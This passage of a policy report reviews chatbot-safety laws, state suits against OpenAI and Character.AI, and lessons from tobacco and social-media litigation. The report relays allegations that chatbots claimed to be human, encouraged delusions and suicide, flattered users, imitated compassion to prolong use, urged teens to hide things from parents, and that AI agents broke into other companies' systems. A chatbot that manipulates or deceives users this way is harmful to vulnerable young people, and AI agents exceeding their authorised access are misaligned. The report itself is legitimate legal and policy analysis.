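Newsom promised to work on another children's AI bill in 2026, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025). Padilla and Bauer-Kahan, whose bills had competed in 2025, each sponsored one half of a joint proposal. Padilla also wrote SB 300, a follow-up to SB 243, which the Senate had passed 38–0 by July, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 300* (2026). By August, both proposals had passed at least one chamber.

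### New York and the laws of 2026

New York's companion chatbot law, S 3008C, came into force on 5 November 2025, 57 days before California's. Like California's law, it requires notifications and a protocol for self-harm, according to MultiState's *State AI Chatbot Regulation Tackles Disclosure and Safety in 2026* (2026). It is stricter in one respect, because companies must remind all users every three hours that the chatbot is not human, including adults such as Zane Shamblin and users whose age the company doesn't know.

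New York's law has a weaker link to the lawsuits. The state enacted it in May 2025, before the Raines sued. Garcia and the Texas families had already sued by then, but that doesn't show that their cases persuaded New York's legislators. Maine, New Hampshire and Utah also passed chatbot laws that year, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026). Some of these laws address problems other than companionship, and Maine's covers only disclosure.

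Legislators introduced many more bills in 2026, with nearly 126 across 37 states by November, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). An August version of the tracker by Gluck and Fryc (2026) lists eleven new laws, ten in states that had none the year before and one that is New York's second. Periodic reminders are the easiest provision to compare.

| Who must get a reminder, and how often | States |
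|---|---|
| Everyone every three hours | New York (2025 law), Colorado, Iowa, Rhode Island |
| Everyone every three hours, and minors every hour | Connecticut, Georgia, Washington |
| Minors every three hours | California, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon |
| Minors every hour | Hawaii |

These reminders may not have helped much in the cases that reached court. The characters Setzer talked to allegedly insisted they were real people, so a reminder might have helped him. But Adam Raine presumably knew ChatGPT was a computer program. His parents' complaint is about what it told him, and a notice every three hours wouldn't have changed that.

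Some newer laws go further than reminders. Washington's is the only enacted law that the tracker marks as addressing sycophancy, the main complaint in the suits over GPT-4o. Oregon's lets individuals sue, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026). Several states, including Georgia and Hawaii, restrict what chatbots can say to minors or how far they can imitate human emotion.

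The lawsuits probably influenced this wave of legislation, but it is hard to say how much in any one state. Gluck and Fryc write that the bills often respond to "high-profile incidents involving chatbot interactions", which would include the deaths of Setzer and Raine. Many legislatures were also meeting for the first time since the Raines sued, and they could borrow from the laws in California and New York. But Meta also drew anger in 2025, when a leaked document showed that its rules allowed chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. Legislators may have acted on that story as much as on any lawsuit.

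Technology companies have tried to shape these laws as well as stop them. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, describes companies seeking wording that would exempt some of their main products. The definitions in these laws therefore matter, because even a strict rule doesn't protect the users of a chatbot it doesn't cover.

Ambrose (2026) raises more principled objections in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. Ambrose argues that legislators are copying ineffective approaches from social media, such as age verification and blanket bans. Ambrose prefers parental controls, industry standards and safeguards against documented harms, and warns that different rules in every state would complicate compliance. The last concern is fair, though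 the largest companies could meet the strictest state's rule everywhere. Parental controls are a weak substitute for the other measures, because they protect only children whose parents turn them on.

### What Congress and the Federal Trade Commission did

On 11 September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to provide information about companion chatbots. They included Character Technologies, OpenAI, Google's parent Alphabet, and Meta. The Commission asked how they tested their chatbots for harm to children and how they made money from users' engagement. It used a power to study an industry without first accusing anyone of breaking the law, so the companies had to answer but did not have to change their products. Even so, Character.AI mentioned regulators' questions when it announced its ban seven weeks later.

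Five days after the Commission's orders, Garcia and Matthew Raine testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Garcia objected to chatbots' memory, and Raine described how a homework helper had become his son's confidant. Congressional hearings have no cross-examination, so nobody tested their accounts as a defence lawyer would have. The hearing let them speak publicly three weeks after the Raines sued, sooner than any court could have.

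Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chaired the hearing, and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the GUARD Act six weeks later. It would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbots to disclose that they are neither human nor licensed professionals, according to Hawley's office (*Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). Companies would have to verify every user's age and could face criminal penalties if their chatbots had sexually explicit exchanges with minors or urged them to harm themselves.

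The penalties would apply to companies that knew about the danger and to those that recklessly disregarded it (Covington, 2026). Including recklessness could make a considerable difference because it is easier to prove than deliberate encouragement, particularly if a company's own classifiers kept flagging a teenager's messages.

The GUARD Act is directly connected to the lawsuits. The Raines, Garcia and Mandi Furniss, another parent, attended the Senate Judiciary Committee's vote on the bill on 30 April 2026, according to National Parents Union's *NPU Applauds Bipartisan Senate Committee Vote Advancing GUARD Act* (2026). Hawley told the committee that the bill was a response to chatbots driving children to suicide, and the committee approved it 22 to 0, as Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, reported.

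The bill then went to the full Senate, which had apparently not voted on it by early December 2026. Civil liberties and privacy groups object that the bill's language is too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*.

The House passed the KIDS Act, a package that includes a reminder every three hours that a chatbot is not human. In August a Senate committee advanced four bills on children's online safety, some of them about chatbots. Several senators called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. As of that month, no chatbot bill had passed both chambers.

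Congress could also override the states' laws with a federal statute, which is called preemption. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would preempt state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would also preempt state laws but would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

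The effect of a national AI law on state chatbot laws would depend on its wording. President Trump's December 2025 executive order called for a national law with an exception for state laws on child safety. Such an exception would probably save California's reminders for minors, but New York's reminders for adults might not survive. A president can't repeal a state statute by executive order. The privacy group EPIC has opposed each federal attempt at preemption since December 2025, and in late November 2026 it was still arguing that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

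### The states' suits against OpenAI

State attorneys general could act without new chatbot laws because every state already has a consumer protection law. In June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight more suits, each in their own state's courts. Bernard and Hendrix note that the suits share lawyers and long identical passages. All the attorneys general except Arizona's are Republicans, and the group is much smaller than the 42 who sued Meta in 2023, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

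They mainly allege that OpenAI told the public ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They cite the company's age ratings for the app, its largely abandoned non-profit status, and a pledge to devote more computing power to safety research that it allegedly did not keep. They also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and suicide, gave dangerous medical advice, and imitated compassion to keep people talking. Arizona says the chatbot sometimes discouraged teenagers from sharing personal information with their parents. The plaintiffs also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent and of losing control of AI agents that broke into other companies' systems.

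The states want civil penalties, damages, and court orders that would change how ChatGPT works, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving AI until OpenAI can show that such AI shares human values. A court is unlikely to grant this restriction in a case about misleading consumers, even if the idea is sensible.

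OpenAI replied that it had built protections for young users that many other AI products lack, but conceded that "no system can be perfect". Spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company wanted rules for the whole industry, "not just one company." OpenAI had introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, and Associated Press' *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI, saying it’s hurting kids* (2026) notes that all the states' allegations may concern events before then. The new version wouldn't excuse earlier deception, but it could make a court less willing to order further changes. The states doubt that it is any safer, and Common Sense Media had reported a week earlier that some of its protections did not work as intended.

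The private lawsuits may have encouraged the attorneys general, who also had an example in Meta's August 2026 settlement with nearly every state. Bernard and Hendrix suggest that the settlement made them more eager to bring similar cases, and many of the claims against OpenAI resemble the ones Meta settled.

### How a deception claim differs from an injury claim

To win, the families have to prove that ChatGPT killed or injured a particular person, which raises the question of whether he would have died anyway. A state generally has to prove only that OpenAI made statements likely to mislead consumers about something that mattered to them. It can cite Adam Raine's death as an example without proving that ChatGPT caused it. Proving causation is probably the hardest part of the families' cases. States can largely avoid it, although they may have to show losses if they want damages as well as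 penalties.

The states can also avoid some of the other arguments that have slowed the families' lawsuits. Consumer protection laws usually cover both products and services, so it matters much less whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Section 230 is a poor defence against claims over a company's own advertising, and the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial claims. But companies could still raise both defences if a state argues that the chatbot's replies were themselves unfair or deceptive.

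Much of the evidence will concern what OpenAI said and what it knew. The states would have a strong example if its engineers knew that safeguards weakened in long conversations while the company was assuring parents that ChatGPT was safe. OpenAI can respond that it disclosed the problem itself, and that general statements about caring for safety are too vague to mislead anyone, though a specific claim, such as an age rating, is harder to defend.

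But if a deception claim rests only on a false promise, the company can fix the wrong by promising less. OpenAI could publish a frank warning about long conversations and leave the model unchanged. The states are asking for changes to ChatGPT partly for this reason, and they also allege that its design manipulates users. Civil penalties would normally go to the state, so a grieving family would still need its own suit to get compensation.

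The two kinds of claim can overlap, and Garcia's suit included both. States have sued both Character.AI and OpenAI. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, soon after the company agreed to settle with Garcia, and the case was still open when the company filed for bankruptcy in October. Bankruptcy automatically pauses most private suits against a company, but not government suits to enforce consumer protection rules, so Kentucky can still seek a court order to change the app. If it wins money, it will have to collect alongside the company's other creditors.

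## Tobacco litigation from 1954 to the 1998 settlement and after

The attorneys general suing OpenAI have a precedent in tobacco, where states forced a settlement after individual smokers had been losing in court for forty years. Good evidence that smoking causes lung cancer existed before the first smoker sued in 1954, so a lack of evidence doesn't explain the delay.

### The 1950 studies and the "Frank Statement"

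The average American adult smoked 49 cigarettes in 1900 and more than 3,500 in 1955, according to *Pursuing Public Health Through Litigation* (Engstrom and Rabin, 2021). By then 68% of men and 32% of women smoked, and lung cancer, rare fifty years earlier, was killing more than 25,000 people a year.

Two surgeons, Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey, had linked smoking to lung cancer in 1939, and a landmark study in *The Journal of the American Medical Association* confirmed the link in 1950, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. The 1950 researchers compared the smoking histories of patients with and without lung cancer and found many more heavy smokers among those with the disease. Such a comparison can show a strong association but can't rule out every other explanation, so cigarette companies could still dispute that smoking caused the cancer.

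The findings reached the public in December 1952, when *Reader's Digest*, then the most widely read magazine in the country, ran "Cancer by the Carton". Cigarette consumption fell in 1953 and 1954. The companies hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, and on 4 January 1954 they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in 448 newspapers. They wrote, "We believe the products we make are not injurious to health," and promised to pay for research and cooperate with public health officials.

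John Hill, who ran the public relations firm, had persuaded the chief executives that funding science to create doubt would work better than ignoring it, but people at the time praised the companies for their candour. The strategy suited a disease that takes decades to develop, because a smoker who felt well could easily believe that the question was still open. Richard Daynard, a law professor, recalled in the American Museum of Tort Law's *Taking on Big Tobacco* that many smokers "said they'd keep smoking until the science was settled". Consumption recovered and did not peak until 1964.

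### Why smokers lost for forty years

Ira Lowe, a factory worker with lung cancer, sued R.J. Reynolds in St. Louis on 10 March 1954, nine weeks after the Frank Statement. He later dropped the case. Other smokers also sued, mostly from 1954 to 1965 and from 1983 to 1992.

Nobody knows exactly how many cases were filed. An internal R.J. Reynolds memo counted 127 up to June 1980, of which only eight went to trial. Rabin, who interviewed lawyers involved in the litigation, put the total by the early 1990s at 275 to 350, while other writers put it at more than 700 or more than 800. About two dozen cases reached trial, and by every count the companies paid no damages. Even the highest total is small for a product that was killing tens of thousands of people a year.

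*A Sociolegal History of the Tobacco Tort Litigation* (Rabin, 1992) attributes the industry's success in both periods to making suits as expensive as possible and never offering to settle. An industry planning document from 1977 told lawyers to "refuse to settle any case for any amount". The strategy was ruthless but rational. Paying even $10,000 for each of 25,000 deaths a year would have cost the companies $250 million annually, so they could afford to spend far more than a case was worth to discourage later suits.

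The companies' lawyers questioned plaintiffs' childhood friends, former spouses, neighbours and doctors. One woman dropped her suits after days of questions about subjects such as her infertility and her adopted son's suicide. The lawyers also won court orders that stopped plaintiffs from sharing the companies' documents with one another, so each family had to pay to find the same evidence again. Most of the plaintiffs' lawyers worked alone. A tobacco lawyer explained in a confidential memo that the companies won by making the other side spend all its money. Otto Pritchard, who sued Liggett in October 1954, went through two trials and two appeals over more than a decade, then gave up before a third trial.

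Plaintiffs who could afford a trial still had to prove that smoking causes lung cancer and that it had caused the particular smoker's cancer, although some people who never smoke also get the disease. That required experts in several fields, and the companies hired their own to contradict them. The law was also unfavourable to plaintiffs. In 1965 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law many judges follow, gave "good tobacco" as an example of a product that is not unreasonably dangerous merely because smoking may be harmful.

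The companies' other main argument was that smokers had known the risk and chosen to take it. This was hard to reconcile with their claim that nobody had proved the risk existed, but defendants are allowed to make inconsistent arguments, and jurors could accept that a smoker had heard enough warnings to be responsible for the result. Engstrom and Rabin think cultural beliefs mattered as much as money. They cite the historian Allan Brandt, who describes control over one's behaviour and health as central to American ideas of responsibility. In opinion polls, people consistently blamed smokers more than cigarette companies for smoking-related deaths.

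By the 1980s the scientific evidence was stronger, and many states had replaced the old rule that a plaintiff's own carelessness could defeat the whole claim. In those states, juries could divide the fault between the two sides. That gave smokers a better chance but also gave the companies another reason to investigate how the smokers had lived.

### *Cipollone v. Liggett*

Rose Cipollone began smoking Chesterfields, a Liggett brand, in 1942, when she was 16. According to Fenswick in *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc.*, she admired the women in the advertisements and took the word "mild" to mean safe. She worried about her health from the start and changed brands several times, eventually to one with a recessed filter and then to a "low tar" one.

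On 1 August 1983 she and her husband sued Liggett and two other manufacturers. The companies' lawyers questioned her for four days, on matters as remote as whether she bit her fingernails. She died of lung cancer in 1984, and her husband continued the case. Justice Stevens (1992), in *Supreme Court Rules Cigarette Labeling Act Preempts Some State Tort Law Claims*, summarises what the jury decided in 1988 after a four-month trial:

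| Question | The jury's answer |
|---|---|
| Did the companies commit fraud or conspire to hide the evidence? | No |
| Did Liggett fail to give adequate warnings before 1966? | Yes |
| Did Liggett break promises about safety in its advertising before 1966? | Yes |
| Was Cipollone herself at fault? | Yes, with 80% of the responsibility |
| Damages for her estate | None |
| Damages for her husband's own losses | $400,000, for the broken promises |

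Cipollone's estate received nothing because New Jersey law barred damages for a plaintiff who was more at fault than the defendant. Christianson writes in *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* that the verdict was still the first of its kind in American history.

The year 1966 mattered because warning labels became mandatory on cigarette packs that January. In 1964 the Federal Trade Commission had proposed requiring every pack and advertisement to disclose that smoking is dangerous and may cause death from cancer. Congress replaced this in July 1965 with a weaker law, under which packs had to say that smoking "may be hazardous to your health", but no authority could require a health warning in advertisements. A second law, in 1969, strengthened the label and banned cigarette commercials on radio and television. It also barred states from imposing any "requirement or prohibition" based on smoking and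 health on the advertising of properly labelled cigarettes.

The companies argued that these laws preempted suits like Cipollone's. If a jury makes a company pay because its advertisements should have said more, the company has to change the advertisements or keep paying, much as if the state had passed a law. An appeals court agreed, so the jury could consider Liggett's warnings only up to 1966. The label also helped the companies because anyone who bought a pack after that date got a warning with it.

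On 24 June 1992 the Supreme Court held that the 1965 law did not block suits for damages. It held that the 1969 law blocked most claims that later warnings were inadequate, but left smokers free to sue for fraud, conspiracy or broken promises. The ruling improved the family's legal position, but the appeals court had already ordered a new trial on other issues.

The family dropped the case on 5 November 1992. By then Cipollone's husband had also died, and their son was the plaintiff. Their lawyers had spent more than $500,000 on expenses alone, so even the original $400,000 award would not have covered them. In another New Jersey suit against Liggett, the plaintiff's law firm asked to withdraw after its costs passed $5 million. Christianson concludes that the companies could delay until their victims died or gave up, which fits what happened to the Cipollones. But the case also brought out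 internal documents that later plaintiffs used.

### Leaked documents and the states' suits

In 1993 whistleblowers began to release more of the companies' internal documents. These showed that the companies had manipulated nicotine, suppressed information about health risks and aimed advertising at children and adolescents. It became harder to argue that smokers had made an informed choice, since the companies had hidden some of the information and many smokers had become addicted while young.

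The plaintiffs' lawyers also became better funded. In March 1994 about sixty leading firms, many of them rich from asbestos cases, each put $100,000 into *Castano v. American Tobacco*, a class action for tens of millions of addicted smokers. The firms sought money for treatment and medical monitoring instead of damages for cancer, so they did not have to prove what had caused each person's illness. A trial judge allowed the class action, but in 1996 an appeals court ruled that differences between the states' laws, among other problems, made a single case unmanageable.

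Mississippi took a more successful approach. On 23 May 1994 its attorney general, Mike Moore, sued the tobacco companies to recover what taxpayers had spent on treating poor smokers. Because the plaintiff was the state, the companies could not easily argue that it had chosen to smoke. The state could also use statistics about smokers as a group, whereas Cipollone's lawyers had to prove what caused one woman's cancer. Like many of the states that followed, Mississippi hired experienced private lawyers who would be paid only if it won.

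Rabin (2008), in *Tobacco Control Strategies*, describes the theory as close to circular. Mississippi argued that the companies had unjustly profited while the public paid for the harm. But the profits were unjust only if the companies, rather than the smokers, were responsible, and individual smokers had been losing on that question for decades. Some economists also argued that states saved money when smokers died early, which was relevant to a claim for costs. No higher court settled these points. In 1995 judges in Mississippi and Minnesota let the suits continue, and the states gained access to the companies' files.

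The files were more damaging than the leaks, showing that the industry had supported misleading research and saw teenagers as "replacement" smokers for customers who would die. By the summer of 1997, about forty states had sued.

Liggett, which had only 2% of the market, was the first company to break with the rest of the industry. In March 1997, 43 years after the Frank Statement, it agreed to acknowledge that smoking is addictive and causes cancer (The New York Times, 1997). It also agreed to hand over documents, let employees testify against other companies, and pay the states a quarter of its pretax profits for 25 years.

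The larger companies then negotiated a national deal worth $368.5 billion. Under it, they would have accepted regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and targets for reducing underage smoking in exchange for protection from future class actions. The deal needed approval from Congress and failed there. Meanwhile, between July 1997 and May 1998, the companies settled separately with Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota for a total of about $40 billion. Minnesota's settlement came during closing arguments.

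### The 1998 settlement

In November 1998 the companies reached the Master Settlement Agreement with the other 46 states. Engstrom and Rabin judge some of its terms much more favourably than others.

| Term | What followed |
|---|---|
| About $206 billion to the states over 25 years | The states spent most of it on purposes unrelated to smoking |
| No billboards or advertising aimed at minors, and limits on sponsorship | Some evidence suggests that companies at times ignored the limits |
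| Closure of the Tobacco Institute and the Council for Tobacco Research, which had spread doubt | The companies could still form new trade associations |
| About $1.5 billion for a foundation to discourage smoking | The foundation estimates that its campaign kept 2.5 million young people from smoking between 2015 and 2018 |
| Public access to internal documents | Researchers can search nearly 15 million documents |

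Most people had expected the states to spend the money on preventing smoking and treating smokers, but the agreement did not require it. From 2000 to 2019, the states spent 2.6% of their income from the settlement and tobacco taxes on prevention and help with quitting. North Carolina gave $42 million to tobacco farmers, and New York spent $700,000 on sprinklers for a public golf course. Engstrom and Rabin partly defend spending the money on other things, arguing that paying for smokers' care had earlier taken money away from parks, roads and libraries. This is a fair argument about budgets, but such spending doesn't help people stop smoking.

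The settlement also gave smokers no compensation of their own. It ended the states' claims, and sick smokers still had to sue.

Individual plaintiffs did a little better than before. In 1996 a Florida jury awarded $750,000 to Grady Carter, a former air traffic controller, ending the industry's winning streak. Yet by January 2007 the companies had paid judgments in only six individual cases. Philip Morris won 44 of the 68 cases that reached a verdict between 1999 and 2019, excluding a large group of Florida suits.

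The Florida suits came out of *Engle*, a class action in which a jury awarded about $145 billion in punitive damages. In 2006 the state's supreme court threw out the award and broke up the class, but it let former members rely on the jury's findings that smoking causes certain diseases, that nicotine is addictive and that the companies had concealed the dangers. By July 2019 Florida courts had tried 258 of these suits. Plaintiffs won 102, the companies won 102, and 54 ended in mistrials. These plaintiffs did better than those suing Philip Morris elsewhere, probably partly because they didn't have to prove the shared facts again. They still lost half the verdicts, mostly because each had to prove an individual case.

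### The racketeering ruling and the FDA

In 1999 the federal government sued the companies for civil racketeering, alleging a long conspiracy to deceive the public. The government hoped to recover hundreds of billions of dollars, but an appeals court ruled that the law allowed only remedies that would prevent future wrongs. After a nine-month trial, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in August 2006 that the companies had committed fraud for fifty years. The Nation's *Big Tobacco and the Historians* quotes her finding that they had "lied, misrepresented and deceived the American public". She ordered them to stop calling cigarettes "light" or "low tar" and to publish corrective statements.

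An appeals court upheld most of the ruling in 2009, but the companies fought over the wording of the statements and didn't begin publishing them until November 2017. Rabin, writing before the appeal ended, thought the remedies added little to the 1998 settlement. He may have underestimated the value of an official finding of fraud, but he was right that the order alone would not change much about cigarettes.

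Regulation of cigarettes came later still. The FDA had claimed authority over them in 1996, but in 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never given it that power. When Congress considered a new bill in 2007, the agency's commissioner objected that it could not properly "approve" a product whose benefits never outweigh its risks. The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act became law on 22 June 2009. It lets the FDA set standards for cigarettes, including limits on nicotine, and bans descriptions such as "light" unless a company can justify them to the agency. The FDA cannot ban cigarettes altogether or reduce their nicotine to zero.

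By then, the 1950 study was 59 years old.

### Filters, "light" cigarettes and other false corrections

Tobacco companies were changing their products long before the FDA had any power over tobacco. They promoted filters as health worries grew in the 1950s and 1960s, and later sold "light" and "low tar" brands. Someone counting new features would have concluded that the industry was responding quickly.

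Companies measured the tar in "light" cigarettes with a machine that smoked each one in a fixed pattern. Tiny holes in the filter let in air, which diluted the smoke and lowered the reading. But people smoke for nicotine, so when the smoke was weaker, they took bigger or more frequent puffs, covered the holes with their fingers, or smoked more cigarettes. As a result, the tar readings fell but smokers' exposure stayed much the same.

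Kessler found that the companies had known this and still marketed these brands as less harmful. The brands may even have increased the harm, because worried smokers could switch to them instead of quitting. Rose Cipollone's changes of brand show the appeal of switching, though nobody can know whether she would otherwise have quit. The government's earlier tolerance of the labels hindered smokers who sued over them. An Illinois court awarded $10 billion against Philip Morris, but the state's supreme court reversed the decision because the Federal Trade Commission had authorised the word "light".

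The companies also offered voluntary rules and campaigns against underage smoking. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes a 1989 planning document for a large British tobacco company, which shows that the industry knew voluntary agreements did not work and promoted them to avoid binding rules. The industry's youth programmes had no effect or increased smoking. According to *Harmful Marketing*, one American campaign, supposedly meant to help parents, was really aimed at politicians and ran in states that were considering limits on marketing to young people.

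The warning label that Congress required in 1965 is harder to judge. It told smokers something true, but the law behind it was weaker than the Federal Trade Commission rule it replaced, blocked warnings in advertisements, and helped the companies in court for decades. The label probably did some good, though less than the Commission's rule would have done.

### What lowered smoking

Surveys have tracked adult smoking since the 1960s. In the table below, the figures up to 2010 are age-adjusted and come from the CDC's *Current cigarette smoking among adults aged 18 and over*. The 2024 figure is from *Tobacco Product Use among U.S. Adults* (Agaku, 2026), and the preliminary 2025 figure is from *America finally crushed smoking—then defunded the playbook* (Stobbe, 2026).

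| Year | Adults who smoked | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 41.9% | The Surgeon General's report was a year old |
| 1979 | 33.3% | Packs carried warnings, and broadcast advertising had ended |
| 1990 | 25.3% | Many places restricted smoking, but no company had paid damages |
| 2000 | 23.1% | The states had settled, and cigarette prices had risen |
| 2010 | 19.3% | Many states had raised taxes, and the FDA had authority |
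| 2024 | 9.9% | Smoking was below 10% for the first time |
| 2025 | 9% | |

Half of the decline in adult smoking since 1965 came before 1990, when no smoker had yet won a case that survived appeal. Lawsuits therefore can't have caused most of that early decline, though its cause can't be identified from these dates. In the 1990s, the busiest decade for litigation, the adult smoking rate fell by only about two percentage points.

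Rabin gives most of the credit to information, smoke-free rules and taxes. The Surgeon General's report of January 1964 reviewed a large body of existing research and included no new experiments. In it, the government's leading health authority stated publicly that smoking causes lung cancer. Cigarette consumption per adult peaked that year. From 1967, broadcasters had to run anti-smoking messages to balance cigarette commercials. These messages worried the industry so much that it came to support a ban on its own broadcast advertising. The ban ended the commercials, but it also ended the stations' obligation to air the anti-smoking messages.

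Smoke-free rules spread from the mid-1970s, especially after reports in 1986 and 1993 found that secondhand smoke causes cancer. The tobacco companies had powerful allies in Congress but struggled to fight small local campaigns nationwide. The rules protected non-smokers directly and made smoking inconvenient. Studies that Rabin cites found that smoke-free workplace laws reduced the share of people who smoke by 3.8% to 6%, and that people who kept smoking smoked 2% to 14% less. An older comparison found that 24% of people smoked in states with extensive rules and 28% in states with none, but such rules are easier to pass where fewer people smoke.

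The evidence on price is stronger. Most studies find that a 10% increase in the price of cigarettes reduces consumption by 3% to 5%. California raised its tax by 25 cents a pack in 1988 specifically to discourage smoking, and 21 states raised theirs in 2002 alone. Rabin notes that many states were at least as interested in the revenue as in reducing smoking. Higher taxes fall hardest on poor smokers, although these smokers may be the most likely to quit because of the cost.

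The 1998 settlement also had its clearest effect through price. The companies passed the cost on to smokers, raising prices by about 39 cents a pack. At $2 a pack, that would be nearly 20%, enough to reduce consumption by roughly 6% to 10% on the usual estimates. Consumption per adult fell by 7.9% between 1998 and 1999. Some of that fall would have happened anyway, but the settlement seems to have worked much like a tax. The increase was less impressive than it sounds, because the makers of premium brands had cut their wholesale price by the same amount in 1993.

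The settlement may have helped teenagers more than adults, because teenagers are especially sensitive to price. Smoking among high school students rose from 28.3% in 1991 to 36.5% in 1997, then fell to 23.2% by 2005. The advertising limits and the new foundation's campaign began in the same period as the price increase, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

Engstrom and Rabin argue that litigation can also act as a catalyst by drawing attention to a harm, uncovering hidden information and changing public opinion, which makes it easier for legislators to act against a powerful industry. Rabin is more cautious in his earlier article. He notes that adult smoking stayed fairly flat after the revelations of the 1990s, so they probably didn't persuade many people to quit, but he accepts that they helped create support for higher taxes. The two accounts are compatible. The catalyst theory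 seems right about the documents, but it is much harder to show how many of the later taxes and smoke-free rules depended on them.

A fall in smoking takes a long time to reduce deaths, because smokers can develop cancer decades after they start. Engstrom and Rabin, writing when 14% of adults smoked, cite an official estimate of more than 480,000 smoking deaths a year. Smoking has also declined unevenly. In 2024, 28.7% of adults whose highest qualification was a high school equivalency certificate smoked, compared with 2.9% of those with a graduate education. Young adults had largely given up cigarettes, but 14.8% of people aged 18 to 24 used e-cigarettes. The Trump administration has since eliminated the federal office that coordinated much of the work against smoking, along with its campaign featuring former smokers.

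## Social media injury litigation

Social media is a closer comparison than tobacco, because the suits against social media companies involve the same age group as the chatbot suits, similar psychological harms and some of the same lawyers. When Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024, families had already spent almost three years arguing that an app's design can injure a child, and judges in two California courts had let their suits continue. Chatbot companies may have responded quickly because these earlier suits had made such claims easier to bring, rather than because of anything particular to AI.

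### From internal research to coordinated lawsuits

The families allege that evidence of harm to teenagers existed years before they sued. Judge Carolyn Kuhl's 2023 ruling in *Social Media Cases*, in Los Angeles County Superior Court, summarises their allegations. A 2017 study allegedly found Snapchat to be one of the worst apps for young people's mental health, behind only Instagram. In 2018 Snap, Snapchat's owner, studied its Streaks feature, which counts the consecutive days two friends have exchanged messages. More than a third of users said keeping a Streak going was extremely or very important, and some called the stress "intolerable".

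In September 2021, *The Wall Street Journal* reported on internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had taken from Facebook (now Meta). According to one slide, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Meta replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues. The correction was fair, and a survey of this kind can't establish cause. The documents mattered to lawyers mainly because they showed that the company had studied the risk.

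Lawsuits followed within months. In January 2022 Tammy Rodriguez, represented by the Social Media Victims Law Center, sued Meta and Snap over the suicide of her 11-year-old daughter, Selena. Many more families sued that year, and the courts grouped the cases into two proceedings, one for California state cases under Judge Kuhl in Los Angeles and one for federal cases under Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland. In May 2023 the plaintiffs in Los Angeles filed a shared 300-page complaint, and each family added a short form about its own child.

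### Why the families sued over design

Under Section 230, a parent who sues because Instagram showed a child posts praising starvation will usually lose, since other users wrote the posts. The families instead sued over features the companies built, such as endless feeds, videos that start automatically, notifications at night, and likes that arrive at unpredictable intervals. They allege that these features cause addiction, lost sleep and depression whatever the child watches.

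This argument had already worked in a smaller case, *Lemmon v. Snap*. Snapchat had a filter that displayed a user's speed on a photo, and many users believed the app would reward them for reaching 100 miles an hour. One boy used the filter minutes before a fatal car crash in 2017. In 2021 a federal appeals court let the parents of two of the dead boys sue, because Snap could have made the app safer without changing anything its users posted.

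Kuhl applied the same test, asking what the company would have to change to meet its alleged duty. Her ruling gives examples of what the test allows and what it rules out.

| What the plaintiffs complained about | What the company would have to change | Does Section 230 bar the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| A filter that seemed to reward fast driving | The filter | No |
| Endless scrolling and notifications at night | The feed and the notification settings | No |
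| Tools that help children hide accounts from parents | The account settings | No |
| A website that steered a man to groups where he found a drug dealer | Which users' posts and groups it showed | Yes |
| Men who met girls through MySpace and assaulted them | Who could communicate on the site | Yes |
| Posts that promote anorexia | Which posts it removed | Probably, if the claim rested on the posts alone |

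The companies replied that users engage with other people's posts, so the features cannot be separated from the content. They have a point, because the features would not addict anyone without posts to look at. Kuhl answered that this was a factual dispute and that a jury might well agree with the companies. Section 230 does not protect a company merely because the harm would not have occurred without users' posts. Everything on Snapchat depends on those posts, so such a rule would protect Snap from almost any claim.

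Her answer deals with the immunity, but at trial the families still have the difficult task of separating the effect of endless scrolling from the effect of the videos. *Social Media Giants Must Face Expert Testimony On Harm* (Clough, 2025) reports that in September 2025 she allowed 10 of the plaintiffs' 11 challenged experts to testify about this. To hold a company liable, jurors had to find that it had been negligent in designing or running the platform, and that the design or operation was a substantial factor in the injury. They could not hold it liable for allowing certain content.

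### What Kuhl allowed and what she rejected

On 13 October 2023, Kuhl ruled on nine of the families' claims. She let two continue, negligence against all the companies and fraudulent concealment against Meta, and dismissed the other seven. Like Judge Conway in *Garcia*, she had to assume that the allegations were true. California procedure also helped the families, because a judge at this stage cannot dismiss only part of a claim. Kuhl found some workable theories of negligence, so the whole negligence claim survived, including any parts that Section 230 might later defeat.

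Four of the rejected claims relied on product liability. Kuhl gave three reasons for thinking that it did not fit:

- Courts developed product liability for mass-produced goods that are the same for every buyer, whereas a platform's algorithm adapts to each user.
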